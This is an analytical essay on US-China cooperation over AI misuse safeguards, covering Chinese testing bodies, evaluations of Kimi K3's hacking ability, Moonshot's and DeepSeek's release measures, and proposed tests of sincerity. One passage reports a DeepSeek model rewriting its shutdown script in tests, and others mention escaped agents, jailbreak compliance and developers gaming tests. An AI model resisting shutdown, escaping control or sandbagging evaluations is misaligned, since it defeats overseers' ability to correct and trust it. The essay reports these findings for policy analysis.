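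Some Chinese experts asked Geopolitechs why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for AI.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which could extend its binding rules. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says in The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Related policy from May calls for developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, so it mainly addresses agents that escape human control rather than criminal misuse.

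The other change, which bears directly on misuse, is a set of export controls that China proposed in October 2026. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the draft was still open for public comment. The most important question is whether publishing a general model's weights would count as an export. Concordia AI's headline on the draft, "not the end of open weight", suggests that it usually would not. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that Beijing may eventually sort open models into tiers with different rules. If either measure kept a dangerous model off foreign platforms, China would for the first time be restricting its own companies in a way that protects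 people abroad, even if its motive was to keep hacking tools from its enemies.

### Who does the testing

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Xue Lan helps to lead, is the nominal counterpart of Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and mainly gives China a voice in international discussions. Unlike AISI, it is not known for publishing reports on named models. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to take over much of the association's international role.

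The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, does more of the testing. In February 2026 it released a much broader set of tests, AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added deception, loss of control and "misuse in dangerous domains". *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT has historically published its results without naming the models, so a buyer or a foreign government cannot tell which company did badly. It also notes that the tests scheduled for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, with no date for the rest. In 2025 CAICT's published results covered only hallucinations (confident false answers) and the security of coding models.

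The published test results are poor, though state bodies deserve some credit for releasing them. In late 2025, a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on phones and other devices. It found little harmful text, but many of the systems struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this from companies that have spent years preparing for tests of content.

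Officials acknowledge the gap. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, told state media in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes a colleague describing a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks. In March TC260 created a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, who wants countries to explore recognising one another's test results. TC260's published priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails and personal data, but have no separate item for biological or cyber misuse. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) described a new state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

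### What outside tests have found

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it chose for comparison. This is the starkest published difference in refusals between the two countries' models, but R1-0528 is far out of date. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American models. Whitford (2025) noted in *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* that the same report criticised DeepSeek's agreement with Communist Party messaging. Agreement with a party line is a poor reason to distrust a model's safeguards against hackers, and CAISI would have done better to address the two subjects separately.

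Concordia AI, based in China, published its first monitoring report in late 2025, covering models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia ran existing public tests of ability and of safe behaviour, then combined the scores into a risk index for each subject. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than half. On another set, 35% of the models refused fewer than 20% of the prompts. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in a test with 31 jailbreak methods.

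The results did not divide neatly by country. Biological risk scores rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, while those for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose at first, then fell. The risk of losing control rose sharply for the American Grok models. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but notably worse on biology.

Those models are now old as well. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. A model that refuses more often can still pose more risk if it has become much more capable, because the requests that get through can do more harm. A change in the tests may also account for some of the rise, since Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July.

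The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), jointly ran the most careful recent test of a Chinese model's hacking ability. They examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, after the company had put it online but before it published the weights. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cyber. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

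The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations. Many clinics would fit that description, and a gang can try again if an attack fails.

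The finding on safeguards was only two sentences long. Kimi K3 never refused to attempt an attack during the evaluation, and its safeguards never stopped it. The American models were scored with their safeguards switched off, so the test did not measure how those safeguards compare with Kimi K3's. The results do mean that an ordinary user could have used all of Kimi K3's hacking ability but not all of the American models'.

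Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms. AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leaders in cyber. It had also called their growing ability "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

There is much less evidence on biology. In September 2026, Moonshot began a safety review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The models failed to refuse in this case, but without the prompts, an expert's judgment of the answers and the same attempt on American models, the incident doesn't show how often they fail or whether the instructions would have worked.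 The earlier test in which Kimi K3 and DeepSeek answered a question that Claude refused doesn't show this either, because the question was harmless.

Only one published result comes close to measuring how much protection is lost when a model runs outside its developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. The tests concerned control of the model, not misuse, but a downloaded copy would also lose its filters against hacking requests.

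### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a safeguard that remains in the model when its weights are shared. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that material about hacking had got into two phases of training, one using a large body of text and the other using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the material from both phases but kept the general programming content, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company also trained a test version without these measures for comparison.

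On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the test version succeeded 90.5% of the time, the public version 81%, and the previous model 33%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced the gain over the previous model by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

The effect was probably modest because a model that can program well can often also find ways to break programs. Moonshot could have cut the score further by removing more programming material, but customers want a model that programs well.

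ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot admits its model can still find security flaws. The company says the model is less capable of this than other advanced models, and that open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 defensively against OpenAI's escaped agents.

This is some evidence that Moonshot will make sacrifices for safety even when no binding Chinese rule requires them. Training a second version through even part of the process uses scarce computing power, and the published model is less useful to people who test their own networks for a living. Moonshot also published the comparison, which showed how little the measure had achieved. A company interested only in appearances might have avoided doing that.

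Moonshot gave up little, however. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, despite any loss of overall quality. Moonshot may also have been responding to pressure, since it had just been embarrassed over assassinations and biological weapons, and the draft export controls had appeared the week before the launch. It must have planned the removal before the draft came out, but it may well have known that something similar was coming. It also published the weights on November 4, eleven days after the announcement, which gave defenders little time to prepare. Deciding not to publish a model that it could sell would be a much better test of its willingness.

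How long the safeguard lasts depends on the cost of retraining the model, which Moulange expected to fall quickly. A researcher could measure the cost of raising the score from 81% to 90.5%, although a gang might not retrain the model for so small a gain. The reported removal covered only cyber material, so it doesn't help answer the biological question.

Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, then once an American company has built a model that can break into a hardened network and put it behind refusals and account checks, Moonshot could release the weights of a nearly as capable model without either safeguard and still meet its aim.

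### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek went further on paper with a new policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. The company will place a model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
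|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model anyone can already download | Standard procedure |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, plus an analysis showing a margin of safety below critical thresholds |

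The policy deals with the third question better than any Chinese rule does. DeepSeek promises to retest a model in all four areas before publishing it, with its external filters switched off, as a gang would run it. The policy also requires the teams that judge safety to be independent of those that manage releases. Ranking each danger separately makes sense too, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be unusually good at virology.

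But DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgment. It does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models, and it has not yet withheld any model, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes. When DeepSeek has a commercially attractive model that falls into L3, outsiders will learn whether the policy constrains the company.

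The tiers also shift when other companies publish models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the level of hacking ability that DeepSeek may release by the standard procedure. This is reasonable for DeepSeek, since a model weaker than Kimi adds little to what a criminal can already download. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest, which recreates the weakest-link problem within one country. Only a limit that applies to all of them regardless of what others have published would prevent this, and in China only the government could impose one.

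### Why the safeguards have been weak

Only about 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies (3.6%) had published safety test results, according to an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno. Indifference is the simplest explanation, though the figure probably exaggerates the neglect, since many of the other models may be small or specialised versions that would not be expected to have a full report. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. DIGITIMES relays a report that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of extreme risks, but its scope and timing are not public. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said there that Chinese authorities are sensitive about AI's dangers, so companies keep such results private to avoid damaging market confidence. She added that American companies publish theirs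 partly to attract investors. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is secretive or indifferent, though secrecy would be easier to fix.

Chinese companies tend to blame a shortage of computing power. A Lawfare article based on meetings with AI researchers in China reports that basically all of them complained of it. The shortage is real, and long tests of agents use a lot of computing power. But asking a model a few thousand harmful questions takes very little compared with training it, and the companies already do this for the content regulator. A shortage of chips may explain why a company has not simulated attacks on twenty networks, but it cannot explain why Kimi K3 agreed to attack the first one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that American rules keep from China. If he is right, the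 excuse is even weaker for Moonshot.

Commercial pressure explains more. Chinese developers win foreign users by offering models that are cheap, run on the customer's own machines and help with security work, three advantages listed in another Lawfare article. A model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to both honest security teams and criminals. If only one company restricts its model, it may lose those users to a Chinese competitor. The changes of autumn 2026 would therefore be easier to sustain, because several companies made them at about the same time. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities.

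The remaining possibility is that Chinese companies are at an earlier stage. American developers also added many of their strongest safeguards only once their models became dangerous. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes how Mythos upset assumptions about what models could do. Moonshot and DeepSeek acted within months, as their own models approached the same abilities, which is roughly when one would expect them to act if they were following the American path with a delay. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. A company that copies abilities this way can acquire them faster than it builds a safety team.

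The explanation for weak safeguards in Chinese models that best fits the evidence is a combination of commercial pressure, a late start, and regulators who examined companies on political content but left misuse abroad to the companies' discretion. Pure indifference fits the months after July 2026 poorly, though it was a reasonable guess that July, when Kimi K3 attacked whatever targets testers gave it. A late start is more forgivable than indifference, but it does more lasting damage in open-weight models than in closed ones, because anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July still has it, even if Moonshot makes its next model safer.

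## Tests of whether China would cooperate

Moonshot removed some hacking material from its training data, and DeepSeek wrote a release policy that it has not yet had to apply to a dangerous model. The Chinese government would probably welcome both measures whether it had begun to take misuse seriously or just wanted to look responsible without giving up much. To tell the difference, US officials have to look for actions that a serious government would be much more likely to take.

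A government is sincere, as the term is used here, if it would keep a misuse safeguard for as long as the other side did, and insincere if it would drop the safeguard once it could gain by cheating. In the earlier payoff tables, a sincere government is in an assurance game and an insincere one is in a prisoner's dilemma. The Soviet government was sincere about eradicating smallpox but not about banning biological weapons, so testing a government's sincerity on one safeguard gives little evidence of its sincerity on a very different one.

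### How much an action reveals

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere about limiting dangerous open-weight models. All probabilities in this section are illustrative.

Beijing then signs a declaration against the misuse of AI. Signing costs almost nothing, so a sincere government would do it with a probability of 95% and an insincere one with a probability of 90%. The official multiplies each figure by the starting belief:

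- Beijing is sincere and signs: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285
- Beijing is insincere and signs: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.630

The new belief is the sincere share of the total, 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.630), or 31%. The signature has added one percentage point.

Suppose that Beijing makes a company withhold the weights of a dangerous model. A sincere government might do this 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. The official's belief that Beijing is sincere then rises from 30% to 72% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07)). If Beijing lets the company publish the weights, that belief falls to 16%.

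The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 6 to 1 for withholding the weights and barely more than 1 to 1 for the declaration. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their comparison of American and Chinese documents because they wanted to know what each government tells its own people.

An expensive action does not necessarily show that a government is sincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that an aggressive state would willingly accept a large loss up front because it would gain even more from being trusted. By the same reasoning, an expensive new safety institute in Beijing would prove little about China's willingness to cooperate. Withholding model weights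 would be stronger evidence because China would give up the foreign users and influence that an insincere government most wants to keep.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds. The Chinese examples below are the author's own.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Possible Chinese example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Xi publicly promises a release limit | He controls the press that would report a broken promise |
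| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens later | A large testing centre | An insincere government can pay too |
| Installment cost | Over time, whatever happens later | Yearly spending on inspections | An insincere government can pay too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits if it cheats | Almost no precedent |

Kydd (2000) states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd's theory predicts.

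Any test of China's willingness to cooperate would need repeating, because even a good signal goes out of date. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can shift as its leaders change, and that its behaviour while weak may not predict its behaviour once strong. A China that holds models back while it trails the United States might stop doing so after catching up. Patell and Guest are writing about an overwhelming military advantage, and much less is at stake in a misuse safeguard, but their reasoning still applies here.

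### Eight tests

The last two columns start from the same 30% belief.

| Test | Cost to China | Who can see the result | Chance of passing if sincere / insincere | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send technical experts to talks | Little | The delegates | 70% / 50% | 38% | 20% |
| Discuss safety without demanding chips | Some bargaining power | The delegates | 60% / 40% | 39% | 22% |
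| Answer a drill on the incident channel | Little | Both governments | 90% / 75% | 34% | 15% |
| Run a common biological and cyber test before release | Computing power, time and some secrecy | Outsiders, in part, once the weights are public | 60% / 30% | 46% | 20% |
| Delay an open-weight release above an agreed danger level | Users, sales and influence | Anyone | 60% / 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Screen DNA orders and accept trial orders | Little, mostly to firms | Whoever places the trial orders | 90% / 60% | 39% | 10% |
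| Act on a shared lead about a criminal group | Police time, perhaps a useful gang | The government that gave the lead | 70% / 30% | 50% | 16% |
| Keep talks open during a political crisis | A way to show anger | Both governments | 50% / 20% | 52% | 21% |

**Technical experts.** MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to pair senior officials with specialists. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top ruling body, but agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that someone so senior would help only if both sides also bring people who understand AI and hacking. Chinese specialists would make a serious discussion of testing possible, though they might come mainly to learn American methods. Their absence would be weak evidence of bad faith because, as Xiao notes, the expertise in both countries is largely in companies and universities,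 while the authority is in government.

**Safety without chips.** *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, then turned to export controls. Using export controls to test sincerity is the author's own idea. A fair test would disregard complaints and depend only on whether Beijing makes a safety measure conditional on getting chips. Outsiders will seldom know whether it does, and Beijing could pass by demanding chips in the trade talks instead, which the same two officials lead.

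**A drill.** This test is also the author's own, although CSET recommends rehearsing costly signals in tabletop exercises. Each government would send one message, marked as an exercise, at an unannounced hour within an agreed month. The other would have two hours to send a useful reply. A pass would show that the line works, but not that Beijing would use it to report an embarrassing accident. One failure might have an innocent cause, such as someone being asleep, but repeated failures would be hard to excuse because replying takes so little effort.

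Passing all three tests would raise the official's belief from 30% to 52% if the results were independent, but they are not, because a single order to be agreeable before a summit could produce all three.

Singer and Graylin have proposed comparing or jointly recognising tests. The author adds that each government would require its developers to run a common test at home before release and report the score. Outsiders could repeat the cyber part on any model whose weights became public, and a matching score would be good evidence of honest testing. Bucknall and colleagues warn that biological evaluations can leak sensitive national security information, so the biological part would have to stay secret. Each country could write its own questions for that part and share only the categories and the pass mark. A developer could still cheat by training its model to do badly on questions it recognises,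 or by reporting scores obtained with the filters switched on.

**A delayed release.** MacCarthy and Schonander think release restrictions should wait until the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust, so using one as an early test is the author's own proposal. The governments would have to agree on a danger level, such as a model completing a particular simulated attack in half of its attempts. The developer would announce the model's result before deciding whether to publish the weights. Without that announcement, a delay would be ambiguous, because a company may keep its weights private just to sell access to the model. A regulator would also have to order the delay. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro without any binding rule, which is evidence about Moonshot more than about Beijing. A failed test would be weaker evidence that China won't cooperate if another company was about to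 publish an equally dangerous model.

**DNA orders.** In this test, the author's own proposal, an agreed body would order harmless DNA sequences that proper screening should flag, without warning the seller. Screening also protects Chinese people, so even an insincere government would probably accept the test, and a pass would be little evidence of sincerity. A refusal would be more worrying than any other failure in the table. Beijing might fear that foreigners were using the orders to spy on Chinese firms, but scientists from a third country could place the orders in both countries. Trial orders to large exporters would miss small firms that don't screen.

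Washington could test whether Beijing would cooperate by giving it a lead on a criminal gang. This test is the author's own idea. In the interview by Hass and Chan, Chan suggests that emergency channels could let the two governments coordinate their responses to an attack where their interests overlap. Xiao wants cooperation against terrorists and transnational criminals, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent in US-China agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. The best lead would concern a gang that attacks foreign hospitals but not Chinese ones, because Beijing would have its own reasons to pursue any other gang. Washington could see whether the gang's servers became inactive, but arrests would be better evidence because a Chinese official might have warned the gang. If Beijing did nothing, that could also mean the lead was poor.

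**Talks in a crisis.** This test, again the author's own, is whether Beijing keeps talking during a crisis. Nobody should start a crisis to run it, but mild ones already occur between the two countries. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models through "malicious campaigns". Bessent and He still met less than two weeks later, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite new American chip controls. Beijing passed both times, but it had trade reasons to keep talking, and a dispute over chips is much less dangerous than one over Taiwan. If Beijing cut off contact over Taiwan again, as it did in 2022, that would not show that it had abandoned safeguards at home.

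### Open questions about the incident channel

The obvious model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington set up under a 1987 agreement with Moscow. It exchanges short, fixed-format messages at any hour about actions that arms-control treaties cover. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in the model but notes that governments could report on nuclear weapons because they owned them, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI. American oversight of those companies is largely voluntary, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. Washington might therefore fail to warn Beijing of an incident because no company had reported it.

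According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and he expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gets into websites without permission. In the same article, Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that warnings could also cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. A threshold low enough to bring warnings before the damage is done could also overwhelm the staff with minor alerts.

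None of these triggers clearly covers a gang that runs a downloaded model on rented computers. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. But if a gang used an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the hospital would discover the attack first, and neither the developer nor its government would know it was under way. To deal with misuse, governments would need to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings, for example whether the developer recognises the model's behaviour and knows how to counter it.

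EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who will staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a separate military hotline, because automated attacks and defences could escalate too fast for people to intervene. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also describes his proposed red lines around energy, finance and healthcare systems.

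The hardest problem is getting the receiving government to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how either government would assure the other that agents inside the other's sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Because an intelligence agency that had ordered an attack would send the same reassurance, a government would have to hand over something useful to be believed, such as the addresses the agents were using or a way to stop them. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

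### What Beijing could ask of Washington

China also has to judge whether the United States is sincere, and it could fairly set its own tests. Xiao has in effect proposed two of the tests below, the pause in restrictions and the protection of visiting experts. The rest are the author's own.

| Test for Washington | What it would tell Beijing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announce no new technology restrictions just before a meeting | Whether the safety talks have any priority | New chip rules came three days before the Shenzhen meeting |
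| Make AI companies report serious incidents | Whether American warnings will be complete | Reporting is largely voluntary |
| Apply the same release limit to American open-weight models | Whether the limit is about safety or about holding China back | Official policy encourages open models |
| Act on a Chinese lead about criminals using American servers | Whether help goes both ways | No known trial |
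| Let Chinese experts attend talks without later visa trouble | Whether frank discussion is safe for them | Xiao says chances to meet have become scarce |
| Keep an arrangement after a change of president | Whether a promise outlasts an election | No AI arrangement old enough to judge |

McGuire could reasonably object that chip controls have nothing to do with misuse, so new ones are not evidence of whether the United States is sincere about safety. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that a Chinese complaint about chips is not evidence of whether China is sincere.

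A test that binds only China may itself cause China to refuse. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Suppose that Washington demands that China withhold a model's weights and offers no matching limit. A sincere Chinese government might become more doubtful about American motives and comply only 20% of the time, down from 60%. If an insincere government would still comply 10% of the time, a refusal should lower the American official's estimate of the chance that China is sincere only from 30% to 28%. An official who still assumed the 60% figure would lower the estimate to 16% and might give up on a partner who would have accepted a mutual limit.

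### Small steps, pressure or waiting

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to begin cooperating without trust, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces that it wants to reduce tension, names a small step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. It keeps its defences and retaliates in a limited way if the other takes advantage. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban that August.

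Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, turned Osgood's idea into a programmed strategy for a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The strategy combined a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice and some retaliation against exploitation. A player who trusts the wrong opponent in such a game loses a few points and can respond in the next round, but a government cannot take back a model that it allowed a company to publish. Irreversible steps should therefore come late or happen on both sides at once.

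The United States could begin by promising to tell China, for six months, about any American AI agent found in Chinese computer systems. If China did the same, the two countries could move on to drills, trial DNA orders and a shared cyber test, and then to a two-month delay in releasing dangerous open-weight models. Either country would lose little by taking an early step if the other did not respond. This sequence is the author's own proposal.

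Small steps are slow, which matters because AISI thinks open-weight models may match the cyber skills of the Astra models in 2027. Rewarding each step also makes it a weaker test of China's intentions. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) shows with a formal model that closely matching a rival's behaviour gives even a hostile rival good reason to cooperate.

Suppose Washington offered to relax some chip rules if Beijing withheld a dangerous model's weights. That might raise the chance of compliance to 80% for a sincere government and 50% for an insincere one. The overall chance that the weights stay private would rise from 25% to 59%. But compliance would raise the official's belief that Beijing is sincere only to 41%, compared with 72% without the reward. Someone who mainly wants to protect hospitals might still accept this trade, but it would be a poor choice for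 learning Beijing's motives.

Threats also make the evidence harder to interpret, because even an insincere government will comply to avoid punishment. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking suggests that pressure can change behaviour for a while. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* offers a reason why it sometimes fails. In two experiments, Benard varied how much it cost people to increase their ability to harm a partner. He argues that aggression deters when such escalation is expensive, but fails to deter aggressive partners when it costs little. Experiments on individuals are a poor guide to how Beijing would behave, but China could escalate in some ways without losing much, such as by restoring its export controls on rare earths. Its companies could also publish a dangerous model, which costs almost nothing once they have built it.

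Waiting for a crisis means relying on fear to persuade governments to cooperate when argument has not. Fear has some effect, since alarm at Mythos helped restart the official dialogue without any disaster. But after a real catastrophe each government might blame the other, and officials who had never met would have to work out within minutes or hours whether they were under attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before a crisis happens.

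The author thinks small steps are the best way to start, provided that the release delay doesn't have to wait for all the other steps to succeed. Washington could offer the delay early, as a limit that applies to both countries' developers at the same time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Washington could propose the delay there. Export controls could continue separately, as long as Washington did not present them as a punishment for failing a safety test or time them to disrupt a meeting.

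### What outsiders can check

Patell and Guest explain why verifying that a state's AI is harmless is hard. Inspectors would have to confirm that known models lack dangerous abilities or will reliably refuse to use them. They would also have to rule out secret models, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

Safeguards against misuse by non-state actors are easier to verify because most of these groups can use only models they can download, rent or steal. A secret model in a Chinese military data centre should worry the Pentagon, but it does not help such groups unless someone leaks or steals it. To check these safeguards, inspectors can concentrate on models that people outside the government can reach.

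| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | What needs access or cooperation | Does it pay if the other side defects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of dangerous training material | How capable a published model is, and how cheaply retraining restores the ability | What the developer removed | Partly, until an equally capable model appears |
| Delayed or limited release | Whether the weights are public | Why the developer waited, and what its tests found | Briefly, if defenders use the time |
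| Checks on users | Whether a test account with false details gets through | How many suspicious accounts the company closed | Partly, since it keeps criminals off that company's servers |
| Refusals and filters | Whether the model answers test requests | Tests before release, and filters reserved for trusted users | Partly, until criminals find a substitute |
| Screening of DNA orders | Whether firms stop trial orders | Records of real customers | Yes |
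| Finding and repairing software flaws | Whether a repair exists and works | Flaws that a government keeps for its own hackers | Yes |
| Incident warnings | Whether a warning preceded an incident that later became public | Incidents that never became public | Only for the side that receives one |

The judgements in the last column are inferences from the earlier payoff analysis. The case for verification is strongest for release delays, where a country that acts alone loses the most. Outsiders can also see the most important fact about a delay without entering the other country.

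Refusals need a tougher check, because users can train them away. Testers should measure how a published model behaves after a modest attempt to retrain it, on about the budget a criminal gang could raise. Testers in Washington and Beijing could download the same model and repeat each other's results. If a few thousand dollars of computing were enough to restore the dangerous ability, the developer's original refusal rate would be almost useless for judging the risk to a hospital.
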